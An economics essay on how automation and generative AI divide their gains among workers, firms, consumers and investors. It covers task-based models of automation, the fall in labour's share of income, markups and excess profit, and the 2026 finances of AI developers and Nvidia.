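Economists now usually analyse automation as a change in who, or what, does each task. Making a car involves welding, painting, inspection, bookkeeping and many other tasks. When a machine can do the welding for less than a welder costs, the firm buys it, and welders have fewer tasks to do. They have to accept lower pay to find other work. But the car is now cheaper to make, so the firm can sell more cars and needs more inspectors and other workers whose tasks still require people.

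Acemoglu and Restrepo put these effects into a formula. In its simplest form, the percentage change in a group's average pay is

growth in output ÷ λ − share of the group's tasks lost ÷ λ − extra pay in the lost jobs × share of tasks lost.

Here λ measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. Suppose λ is 0.5, output grows by 1 percent, and machines take over 5 percent of a group's work, in jobs that paid 20 percent more than the group's average. The growth in output raises the group's pay by 2 percent, the lost tasks lower it by 10 percent, and the loss of higher-paying jobs lowers it by another 1 percent. In total, the group's pay falls by 9 percent, while a group that loses no tasks gains 2 percent.

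This simple form assumes that each group does only its own kind of work. But displaced welders might apply for warehouse jobs and push down pay there, which would spread the damage to other groups and reduce the welders' own loss. The loss of the extra pay in their old jobs does not spread this way.

Automation hurts pay most when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. The worker still loses the task, but the saving is too small to increase output much. Acemoglu and Restrepo have called such machines "so-so technologies". A very large saving can have the opposite effect. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, but demand for tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened many more, according to research by Bessen cited by Aghion and colleagues.

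Improving machines that firms already use also increases output without taking more tasks from people, and new kinds of work can replace the lost tasks. The model therefore doesn't predict whether automation will raise or lower pay in general, but it does predict that automating more tasks will lower labour's share of value added unless new tasks for people make up for it. The fall in labour's share at French adopters fits this prediction.

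### Savings that come out of workers' pay

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that firms tend to automate well-paid jobs first. Firms do this because they compare the cost of a machine with the wage they pay. For society, the relevant comparison is between the machine's cost and what the worker could produce elsewhere.

In the example of the 1,000 units, the firm's $100,000 of hand labour was worth only about $74,000 in other jobs. If the machine had cost $95,000 instead of $40,000, the firm would still have bought it to save $5,000. But the country would have spent $95,000 to free labour worth $74,000, a loss of $21,000. Any machine costing between $74,000 and $100,000 would raise the firm's profit or lower its prices while making the country poorer.

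The firm and its workers could avoid this loss by agreeing on lower pay. At $90,000, the firm would save more than with the machine, and the workers would earn more than they could elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that such deals mostly don't happen, because union contracts, licensing rules or the need to motivate staff keep pay from falling. Where employers and unions bargain over both pay and jobs, automation need not cause this loss.

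Acemoglu and Restrepo's main evidence is how pay changed among similar American workers between 1980 and 2016. If firms automated the best-paid jobs first, pay should have fallen most near the top of each exposed group and less at the bottom, where workers had no extra pay to lose. Pay at the very top might also hold up if machines couldn't do those jobs. The two economists divided workers into detailed demographic groups and found just this, with the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within a group. This pattern may help explain why inequality among workers without a college degree stopped growing in the 1990s, even as they fell further behind graduates.

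Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the increase in pay inequality between demographic groups since 1980 to automation. Lower demand for the groups' work accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and the loss of well-paid jobs accounts for the other 10. After the offset described earlier, they estimate that automation raised total factor productivity by only 0.3 to 1.3 percent over 36 years, and consumption by 0.45 to 1.95 percent.

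Such a small net gain suggests that much of what firms saved came from workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, competing firms pass their savings on to buyers, so a welder's lost wages end up as slightly lower prices for everyone who buys a car, and a tax on the carmaker's profit could not recover them.

### What each study found

| Study | Prices | Profits | Wages | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
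| Aghion and colleagues, French firms, 1995–2017 | Fell | Rose | No clear change | Rose at adopters, fell at rivals |
| Aghion and colleagues, French industries | Fell | Rose, imprecise | No clear change | Rose where import competition was strong |
| Mileni Munari, French firms, 2003–2019 | – | – | High-skill pay rose relative to low-skill pay | Shifted towards high-skill workers |
| Graetz and Michaels, 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Fell | – | Rose slightly | No clear change in total, low-skill share fell |
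| *Robots and Jobs*, American areas, 1990–2007 | – | – | Fell | Fell |
| Dauth and coauthors, German regions, 1994–2014 | – | – | No clear rise on average | Fell in factories, rose in services |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, American workers, 1980–2016 | – | – | Fell for exposed groups relative to others | – (assumes full employment) |

*A dash marks an outcome for which the study has no main estimate.*

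## Rising profits and labour's falling share, 1980 to now

Studies of robots cover particular industries and regions, but the national accounts cover everyone's income, so they can show whether the share going to workers as a whole has fallen. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) reports that labour's share of American business output outside farming stayed near 63 percent through the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

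Employees' pay and benefits also fell from 58 percent of US gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent, according to Briefly's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, a digest of Wall Street Journal figures. A year later, employees' share was 49.6 percent. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

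### What each measure counts

The size of the fall depends partly on how statisticians treat the self-employed. A plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on tools and a van. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees, and counts the rest of their income as capital income. If employees average $40 an hour, a plumber who makes $80 is counted as earning half of it from capital. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an article for the Tax Foundation think tank, estimate that this method attributed less than a fifth of self-employment income to capital in 1990 and attributes about half today. Self-employment income is 6.7 percent of gross income, so this change alone would lower the Bureau's figure for labour's share by two or three points.

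Gross income also includes money that neither workers nor owners receive. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly 17 cents of every dollar went to replace worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10 cents went to governments in taxes on production and company profits. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the fall and rise in the net capital share*, argues that earlier studies of capital's share missed the growing role of depreciation. DiSalvo and York exclude both depreciation and these taxes, and find that employees received about 69 percent of income in the late 1940s, about 75 percent in the 1970s and 68.3 percent in 2026. They call this a round trip and say today's share is nothing new.

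The comparison with the 1940s leaves out most of what farmers and shopkeepers earned. The self-employed received another 18 percent of income then, much of it for their own work, and receive 9.1 percent now. If all self-employment income counts as pay, labour's share has fallen from about 87 to 77.4 percent and capital's has risen from about 13 to 22.6 percent. More than half of capital's rise came after 2000.

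Tax law has led some American business owners to report their pay as profit. After a reform in 1986, many switched to legal forms that pay no corporate income tax and pass profits straight to the owners. A doctor who owns a clinic might now take $200,000 as salary and $200,000 as profit, when all $400,000 would once have been salary. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, estimate that such changes account for a third of the fall in labour's share of corporate income between 1978 and 2017. NBER's *Rise of Pass-Throughs Understates Labor's Share of Income* (2022) puts the whole fall at about five percentage points, so the correction is between one and two points. Pay in company shares causes a similar error. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) explains that when an employee's shares rise in value,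 the tax rules tend to count some of the gain as capital income.

| American measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Business outside farming, with estimated pay for the self-employed | about 63% (late 20th century) | 53.0% (Q3 2026) |
| Employees' pay, share of gross domestic income | 58% (1980) | 49.6% (Q3 2026) |
| Employees' pay, share of income after depreciation and taxes | about 75% (1970s) | 68.3% (Q2 2026) |
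| The same, plus all self-employment income | about 83% (2000) | 77.4% (Q2 2026) |
| Corporations only | about 63% (around 1980) | about 58% (2017) |

Every measure shows that labour's share has fallen by 5 to 10 percentage points since the 1970s or later. The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, accepts the tax correction but thinks the rest of the fall reflects workers' weak bargaining position. He quotes the Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip, who found that hourly wages had risen 3 percent after inflation since the end of 2019, and profits 50 percent.

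The trend in other rich countries is less clear. In 2014 the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share had fallen by about five percentage points across many countries since the early 1980s. But many countries count self-employed people and housing as part of the corporate sector, which makes labour's share of that sector look lower. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020), Gutiérrez and Piton adjusted for these differences and found that the share had held steady or risen in every major advanced economy except the United States and Canada.

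### Housing

Part of capital's gain went to people who own homes. Rognlie found that capital's share of net income in developed economies had risen since 1948 entirely because of housing. In the other sectors combined, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then rose by about as much. Housing income includes the rent tenants pay and imputed rent, which is statisticians' estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Since most of the postwar rise in house prices came from land, Rognlie's finding fits Henry George's prediction better than an explanation based on corporate power. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that rental income grew 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68 percent.

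But housing cannot explain all of the fall in labour's share. Measuring from 1948 hides the rise in capital's share in other sectors after the 1970s, when labour's share fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes owner-occupied homes from business output, yet its figure for labour's share has dropped by about ten points.

### Cheaper machines and automation

Economists have proposed many explanations for the rest. Grossman and Oberfield review the research in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022), and observe in a shorter article that the published causes together seem to explain the fall "many times over". Many of the estimates must therefore be too high, or several of them must measure the same cause under different names.

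Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed roughly half of the global fall in labour's share to cheaper capital goods, above all computers. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which they estimated at about 1.25, while Allen put it at only 0.2 for industrial Britain. With an elasticity of 1.25, if equipment becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 12.5 percent more of it per worker, so their spending on equipment rises by about 2 percent relative to their wage bill. Neiman has since written that labour's share generally fell most where computing and communications equipment became cheapest.

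With an elasticity below 1, the same price cut would raise labour's share. At 0.8, firms would use only about 8 percent more equipment and spend about 2 percent less on it relative to wages. Published estimates run from about 0.5 to 1.5, many of them below 1, so the explanation depends on a number economists have not settled.

A machine that takes over a whole task may be much easier to substitute for workers than capital in general. In *The Future of Labor*, Cheng, Drozd and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,618 Chinese manufacturers about the robots and computer-controlled machines they bought between 2015 and 2017. Subsidies for this equipment varied by city and industry, so firms faced different prices for reasons unrelated to their own sales. They used these differences to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 3.8 between automation equipment and the labour it replaces, which means a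 modest fall in the equipment's price leads firms that are already automating to replace a lot of labour.

This is consistent with lower estimates for the whole economy. A robot can replace a worker who uses a hammer, but the factory still needs a building, managers and sales staff, and many firms cannot automate at all. Cheng and colleagues find that the national effect depends on how far automation has spread between firms. The firms they studied operated under a large government programme to promote automation, so the national result may not hold in countries without one.

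The strongest evidence against both technological explanations comes from other countries. French and German firms could buy the same computers and robots as American firms, and Germany installed many more robots. If technology alone had reduced labour's share in America, the share should also have fallen in France and Germany, but Gutiérrez and Piton find that it did not. Technology may still have had different effects under different labour laws and tax systems.

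### Large firms with small wage bills

A country's labour share can fall even if no firm changes the share it pays its workers. Suppose one firm pays workers 70 percent of its value added and another pays 40 percent, and each produces $100 million. Workers receive 55 percent overall. If the second firm grows to $200 million while the first shrinks to $50 million, workers' overall share drops to 46 percent.

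Autor and four coauthors argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that this happened in much of the American economy. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from 38 to 43 percent in the average manufacturing industry and roughly doubled in retailing. Labour's share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. In manufacturing, it fell from about 61 percent in the 1960s to 41 percent in the 2000s. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) summarizes research that attributes this entire fall to output shifting towards producers with low labour shares.

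The New York Fed's figures are consistent with this. Its economists found that the recent falls in labour's share, including the one since the pandemic, happened within industries, not because activity shifted from industries that use a lot of labour, such as health care, to those that use little. They also found that labour's share has moved since the pandemic much as it did in earlier cycles.

Concentration figures don't show why large firms gained market share. A retailer with better software may charge less than its rivals and still earn more on each sale, so its customers share the gain. Another may grow by buying competitors and then raise prices. National figures can also mislead, because a chain that opens a store in a small town raises concentration nationally while giving local shoppers more choice. In work cited by the 2025 paper, Harrison used millions of firm records and found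 that technology had done more than market power to lower labour's share.

### Markups and excess profit

In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated markups, a measure of pricing power, from how much firms sell for each dollar they spend on inputs they can adjust quickly, such as materials and production staff. In 1980, American firms on the stock market charged on average 21 percent more than the cost of making one more unit. In 2016, they charged 61 percent more. The typical firm's markup hardly changed. The average rose because the highest markups went up and because firms with high markups gained sales.

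The main objection is that firms now spend more on things this cost measure leaves out, such as software, research, marketing and head offices. A company that spends $1 billion writing a program and almost nothing copying it must charge well above the cost of a copy to break even. If firms had no such overheads, a markup of 61 percent would leave 38 percent of sales as profit. The three economists estimate that profit, after overheads and the cost of capital, rose from about 1 percent of sales in 1980 to about 8 percent. That is a large increase, but most of the markup still covered other costs.

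In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), Simcha Barkai estimated companies' capital costs by multiplying the value of their capital by the return investors needed, then adding depreciation. He treated the income left after wages and capital costs as excess profit. Between 1984 and 2014, labour's share of the value added of American corporations outside finance fell by about 7 percentage points. The share going to capital costs also fell by about 7 points, while the share going to excess profit rose by about 13. If cheaper machines had been the main cause of labour's decline, the share going to capital costs should have risen.

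Estimates of excess profit depend heavily on the return investors need. Suppose a company has $100 million of value added, pays $65 million in wages and owns $200 million of equipment and buildings, which lose 7 percent of their value each year. If investors need a 6 percent return, the capital costs $26 million a year and excess profit is $9 million. If interest rates then fall and investors need only 3 percent, the capital costs $20 million and excess profit rises to $15 million, although nothing in the company has changed. Interest rates fell a long way after the early 1980s. If the return investors needed from risky companies fell less than the return on bonds, some of Barkai's excess profit was a normal return for risk.

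The company may also own things that the accounts leave out or undervalue, such as designs, a brand or a well-organized staff. Part of the $15 million would then be a normal return on them. In *Accounting for Factorless Income in the United States* (2019), Karabarbounis and Neiman use "factorless" income to mean what remains after wages and the estimated cost of measured capital. They concluded that unmeasured capital could plausibly account for all factorless income in recent decades. But the same method implies that unmeasured capital made up more than half of the capital stock in the 1960s, which they found harder to believe. They also doubted that excess profits were the explanation, because profits would then have been even higher in the 1960s and 1970s than now. They favoured a third explanation, that bond yields are a poor guide to what business capital costs.

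*The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) counts intangible capital alongside buildings and equipment, and finds that excess profit has stayed around 18 percent of GDP since 1970. Labour's share fell from about 69 to 62 percent over that period. The paper attributes most of the fall to a larger return on capital, although the yearly figures vary too much to be sure. These results depend on the assumption that listed companies are representative of the whole economy. The estimate contradicts the claim that rising excess profit caused the fall in labour's share but, if correct, it also means that excess profit has been very large throughout the period.

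An analysis quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) found that the return on capital in corporations outside finance remained above its historical norm in the first quarter of 2026. All of these explanations predict a high return on measured capital, so this finding doesn't distinguish between them.

### Which workers share in a patent's income

When a firm earns excess profit, some of its workers may get part of it. *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), by Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar, measured how much. The paper matched American patent applications to the tax records of firms and their employees, and compared firms whose applications the patent office allowed at its first decision with firms whose applications it initially rejected. The two groups had similar prospects beforehand, so later differences probably came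 from the patents. Most patents are worth little, so the paper used details known at the time of application to predict which would be valuable.

A valuable patent raised the firm's income per worker and what it paid them. Workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar of income. Those who had been at the firm since the year of the patent application gained about twice as much for each extra dollar of income per worker. Pay for new recruits did not change, and the gains went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale, who also became less likely to leave. Kline and coauthors conclude that firms share the extra income with experienced staff because replacing them would be expensive.

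The extra pay is a worker rent, since new recruits' pay suggests that the going wage had not changed. Workers received it without negotiating a contract like the one at General Motors, where the gains went to the whole workforce. The study covers firms seeking their first patents, many of them small, so its findings may not apply well to giant companies. It also leaves out what customers gained, measuring only how a firm divides its patent income with its staff. Still, the findings mean that a tax on an innovative firm's profit would reach only about 70 cents of each extra dollar, though the government could tax the other 30 cents as wages.

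### Automation and the return on wealth

Owners of capital can gain from automation without any excess profit. In standard growth models, a higher return leads people to save more until the extra capital pushes the return back to its old level, and workers then receive the whole long-run gain. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo instead assume that families sometimes lose their fortunes, for example through bad luck or heirs who spend them, and have to start saving again. Lasting capital accumulation then requires a return high enough to replace the lost wealth.

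In the simplest version, with no long-run growth, this gives

return on wealth = ρ + p × capital's share of net income,

where ρ is the return at which people would neither add to their wealth nor run it down, and p is the fraction of fortunes lost each year. Suppose ρ is 3 percent and p is 4 percent. If automation raises capital's share from 20 to 30 percent, the return rises permanently from 3.8 to 4.2 percent. A family that keeps its fortune then sees it grow by 1.2 percent a year instead of 0.8 percent, so the gap between the wealthy and everyone else widens. Wages may stagnate meanwhile, because some of the productivity gain is paying for the higher return.

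In Allen's account of Engels' pause, saving eventually catches up with the demand for capital and wages recover, but in the model by Moll and coauthors, the return on capital never falls all the way back to its earlier level. They conclude that automation explains part of the rise in American income and wealth inequality since 1980.

Interest on government bonds fell for most of that time, which is an obvious difficulty for Moll and coauthors' account. They reply that returns on business capital, which automation makes more valuable, did not fall with bond yields. Barkai counts the gap between the two returns as excess profit, while Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute it to mismeasured capital costs. The gap is clear in the data, but its interpretation matters for a tax. Taxing the higher return in Moll and coauthors' model would reduce the capital that people build up, while taxing a true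 excess profit need not.

### When a lower share comes with higher pay

Autor and Kausik argue that American workers would earn more if their share of income were smaller, because output per hour would rise by more than the share fell. They prove that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour worked. They estimate that the actual share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they examined. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in labour's share would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent.

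They also estimate that labour's share rose slightly in the other eleven countries between 1995 and 2021, which held back wages there. That fits Gutiérrez and Piton's finding that the long fall was mainly North American.

The size and even the direction of the estimated effect depend on how one measures capital. In the simplest version of their model, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, a 1 percent fall in labour's share changes the wage by

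(labour's share × ln k) − 1 percent,

where k is capital per hour worked. With a labour share of 0.6 and $250 of capital per hour, the wage rises by about 2.3 percent, close to their American result. But if one writes the same capital as 0.25 thousand dollars, the formula gives a fall of 1.8 percent. By working in single dollars, the model in effect assumes that automation raises output whenever workers have more than $1 of capital per hour. Nothing in economics makes $1 the right threshold, so the 2.4 percent figure, and the estimate that a falling share produced 16 percent of American wage growth, deserve little weight.

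Pay can still rise while labour's share falls. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American hourly pay grew 1.0 percent after inflation, so workers were better off on average, but output per hour grew faster, at 2.1 percent. These figures can't show whether pay would have grown faster or slower if labour's share had held steady.

### Whether innovators now keep more

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the gain uses data that end in 2001, just as labour's share began its long fall. Taken at face value, Barkai's results suggest much larger profits in the years since. He finds that excess profit rose by 13 percent of the value added of corporations outside finance. These corporations produce about 51 percent of American GDP, so the rise equals 6 to 7 percent of GDP, whereas Nordhaus put the profit from innovation at about half a percent of business output.

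Innovation alone could hardly have produced such large profits. By Nordhaus's formula, if productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year, as in his data, and innovators still lost a fifth of their advantage to imitation each year, they would have to keep all of each cost saving at first to earn a profit margin of 7 percent. If they lost only 5 percent a year, keeping a fifth of each saving at first would be enough, since 0.2 × 0.013 ÷ (0.05 − 0.013) is about 7 percent. But output per hour grew by only 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, compared with a postwar average of 2.2 percent. With fewer new savings, innovators would have needed to keep a larger share of each one. Firms can also profit without any new savings, by buying up rivals or holding down the pay of staff who can't bargain.

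The 6 or 7 percent probably includes payment for risk and a normal return on software, designs and other assets that the accounts undervalue, neither of which is excess profit. Owners' pay that tax law counts as profit, and the shares that firms give their senior staff, also raise the measured income of capital. No study has separated all of these for the same firms and years, so estimates of the rise in excess profit range from almost nothing to Barkai's figure.

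The evidence of rising profits is much stronger for the largest and most profitable firms than for the average firm. Markups rose most where they were already high, and sales moved towards firms that spend little of their income on wages. A few innovators may therefore keep much of their gains for many years, even if most still lose theirs to imitators as quickly as Nordhaus thought.

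## Who has gained from generative AI since 2022

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or pictures on request. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late 2025 about 56 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Most of them pay nothing, so sales figures leave out much of what they gain. AI developers now sell a great deal to businesses, but OpenAI still spends about twice its revenue. The clearest large profits so far have gone to Nvidia, which designs most AI chips.

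### What users would want for giving it up

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used a choice experiment to estimate the gain to American users. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each user saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500.

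One such answer says little about one person, but the share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted the curve

share who accept $p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)),

choosing α and β to match the answers. Half of users would accept about $11.40, which is the median value. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500, and comes to $124.50. The total is then

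$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year.

A survey in July 2025 had given a mean of $98 and a total of $116 billion.

The mean is eleven times the median because a minority of users asked for a lot of money to give up access. If everyone valued AI tools at the median, the total would be only about $16 billion a year. The published mean and median imply that β is about 0.41, so one can recalculate the total with other upper limits on the value of one person's access.

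| Highest monthly value counted | Mean | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | about $38 | about $53 billion |
| $200 | about $64 | about $89 billion |
| $500 (the published estimate) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $201 | about $279 billion |

On this curve, about 29 percent of users would refuse $100, and they account for more than nine tenths of the $172 billion. Because β is below 1, the curve falls so slowly that the total would grow without limit as the cap rose. The total therefore depends as much on the choice of a $500 cap as on people's answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative because 12 percent of people refused even $500. But the fitted curve puts that share at about 17 percent, so it probably overstates how many people value these tools very highly.

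Asking what people would accept to give something up also tends to produce higher figures than asking what they would pay for it. A student with $30 a month to spare might refuse $200 to lose a chatbot, yet pay no more than $20 to get it back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that compensation is the right measure of welfare for something people already have. But willingness to pay matters more for the split between buyers and sellers, because no company could collect the other $180. Only a quarter of the people surveyed had a paid subscription, and some of those had it through an employer.

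The offer also covered every AI tool at once. Someone who would want $200 to give up all of them might accept almost nothing to give up just one, since another would do the same job. People in the survey used 2.6 products on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not value access differently. If the products are close substitutes, competition should let ordinary users keep most of the benefit.

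The survey's choice between keeping access and receiving money was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when the choice is real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect this error to be similar in each survey, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated total. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's latest update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion, 58 percent more than a year earlier. Until March, most of the growth came from users valuing the tools more. Since then it has come from new users, while the average value per user has fallen slightly, perhaps because the new users care less about AI than those who adopted it first. Because the average is no higher than in March, the total implies at least 122 million users.

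Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated the consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for the four main sellers. Their estimate appeared in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The median value in a small survey that December was 52 cents a month. The 2026 paper similarly compares the surplus with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025 and concludes that consumers capture most of the gain, as Nordhaus found for earlier innovations.

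That comparison is already out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of this came from businesses and from other countries, so it isn't directly comparable with a survey of American users, but sellers' revenue is no longer tiny relative to the surplus. Revenue is also a poor measure of what sellers gain when their costs exceed it. If investors are paying for part of a free service, some of the users' surplus is a transfer from those investors rather than a gain from better technology.

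### Developers' sales and losses

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gave the first detailed view of its finances. It covered the first half of the year, and a November amendment added the third quarter. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents that the press obtained.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
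| Anthropic operating profit | −$1.7bn | $1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Anthropic adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |
| OpenAI revenue | about $5.7bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| OpenAI adjusted operating profit | – | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn |
| OpenAI adjusted operating margin | – | −150% | −109% |

*First-quarter dollar figures are worked out from later reports. A dash marks a figure not reported.*

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, one of the largest any company has recorded. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and under accounting rules that increase counts as a loss even though no money left the business. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) calculates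 that Anthropic's operations produced about $3.45 billion more cash in those six months than the company spent, including on equipment.

Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. The adjusted margin leaves out the donations and the shares that Anthropic gives its staff, which are a cost to other shareholders and income to employees. The gap between the two measures suggests that the shares were worth about $1.1 billion in the quarter, or roughly $200,000 for each of the company's 5,300 employees. A few thousand people who build AI have so far gained far more from it per head than any group of workers who use it.

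OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. In the third quarter it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, according to figures in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI revenue of $13.1 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

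Investors expect much larger profits later. Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). If shareholders want a return of 8 percent a year and expect profits to grow by 4 percent a year forever, that valuation requires profits of $60 billion a year from the start. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, or $10 billion a year, before tax and the cost of staff shares. Buyers of internet shares in 1999 also bet on how much of a new technology's gains its sellers would keep.

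### Whether developers can keep their profits

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the cheapest model able to match the original ChatGPT on a standard test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. That is a fall of more than 99 percent in less than two years, while the price of cotton yarn took more than forty years to fall by about 90 percent.

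Open models also push prices down. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it and sell access. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called R1 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with OpenAI's $60. Once several firms can run the same model, they are like the firms in the first example that could all buy the machine, and the price tends towards the cost of computing.

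The highest-paying customers, however, mostly buy the newest models, which only a few developers sell, so a developer can earn a good margin while its model stays ahead. In Nordhaus's terms, the starting share α may be high, but it decays quickly. If rivals matched half of a new model's advantage within six months, the decay rate would be about 140 percent a year, compared with the 20 percent Nordhaus assumed for the whole economy. A developer would then have to keep paying to develop new models just to hold its margin.

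The latest accounts also show some price pressure at the top of the market. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. That is a little over 3 percent of what the quarter's revenue would otherwise have been. OpenAI made what Dina calls "aggressive price cuts" in the same period, and its revenue growth rose from 18 percent the quarter before to almost 50 percent, while Anthropic's slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent.

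In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes much of the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. If that is right, many customers were able to send new work to another supplier within a few months. But Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so existing customers did not leave in large numbers.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, takes the opposite view of Anthropic's prospects. It lists pricing power among the company's strengths and gives $6 trillion as a possible "base case" for its value. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total.

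AI firms can have high retention without lock-in, which exists only when switching is itself expensive. A company may spend nine times as much because the models became good enough to do more of its work, and could still switch if a rival offered the same for half the price. Lock-in was low when customers mostly sent questions to a model and read the answers, since a programmer could redirect the questions by changing a few lines of code.

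AI developers are trying to make it harder for customers to switch by selling finished applications. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex works in a company's files, follows its rules and connects to its other software. Staff learn how to use it and build procedures around it. A customer that switched would have to redo this work, so it might stay even if a rival's model were somewhat cheaper. Applications also bring in money that would otherwise go to other software firms. But many popular programming tools let users choose between models from several developers, which makes switching easy.

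Large intermediaries also limit what developers can keep. Nolan notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it for users. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and buyers of that size can bargain for discounts.

Anthropic hopes for a more lasting advantage, according to Mowshowitz. Its business plan depends on using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A developer whose lead kept growing this way would face much weaker price competition. The third-quarter figures don't show such a lead yet, since OpenAI gained ground that quarter.

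### Chips, data centres and power

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion after tax on revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its profit was 56% of revenue, and $107.6 billion of the revenue came from data-centre equipment. In almost the same three months, OpenAI and Anthropic together made an adjusted operating loss of about $8.4 billion.

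Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent, so products that sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. That is a markup of about 4, compared with the average of 1.61 that De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger found for listed American firms in 2016. Some of the difference pays for research on future chips, but even after generous allowances for research and a normal return, most of a profit this large must be excess profit. Whether it lasts depends on rivals, including Google and Amazon, which now design their own AI chips.

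Much of the money comes from investors rather than from savings that AI has produced. OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter, and shareholders and lenders covered the rest. Nvidia profits immediately from a chip bought with their money, but any gain to the chip's users comes later, if at all. If AI saved less than investors expect, Nvidia's past profits would have been a transfer from the investors who lost their money.

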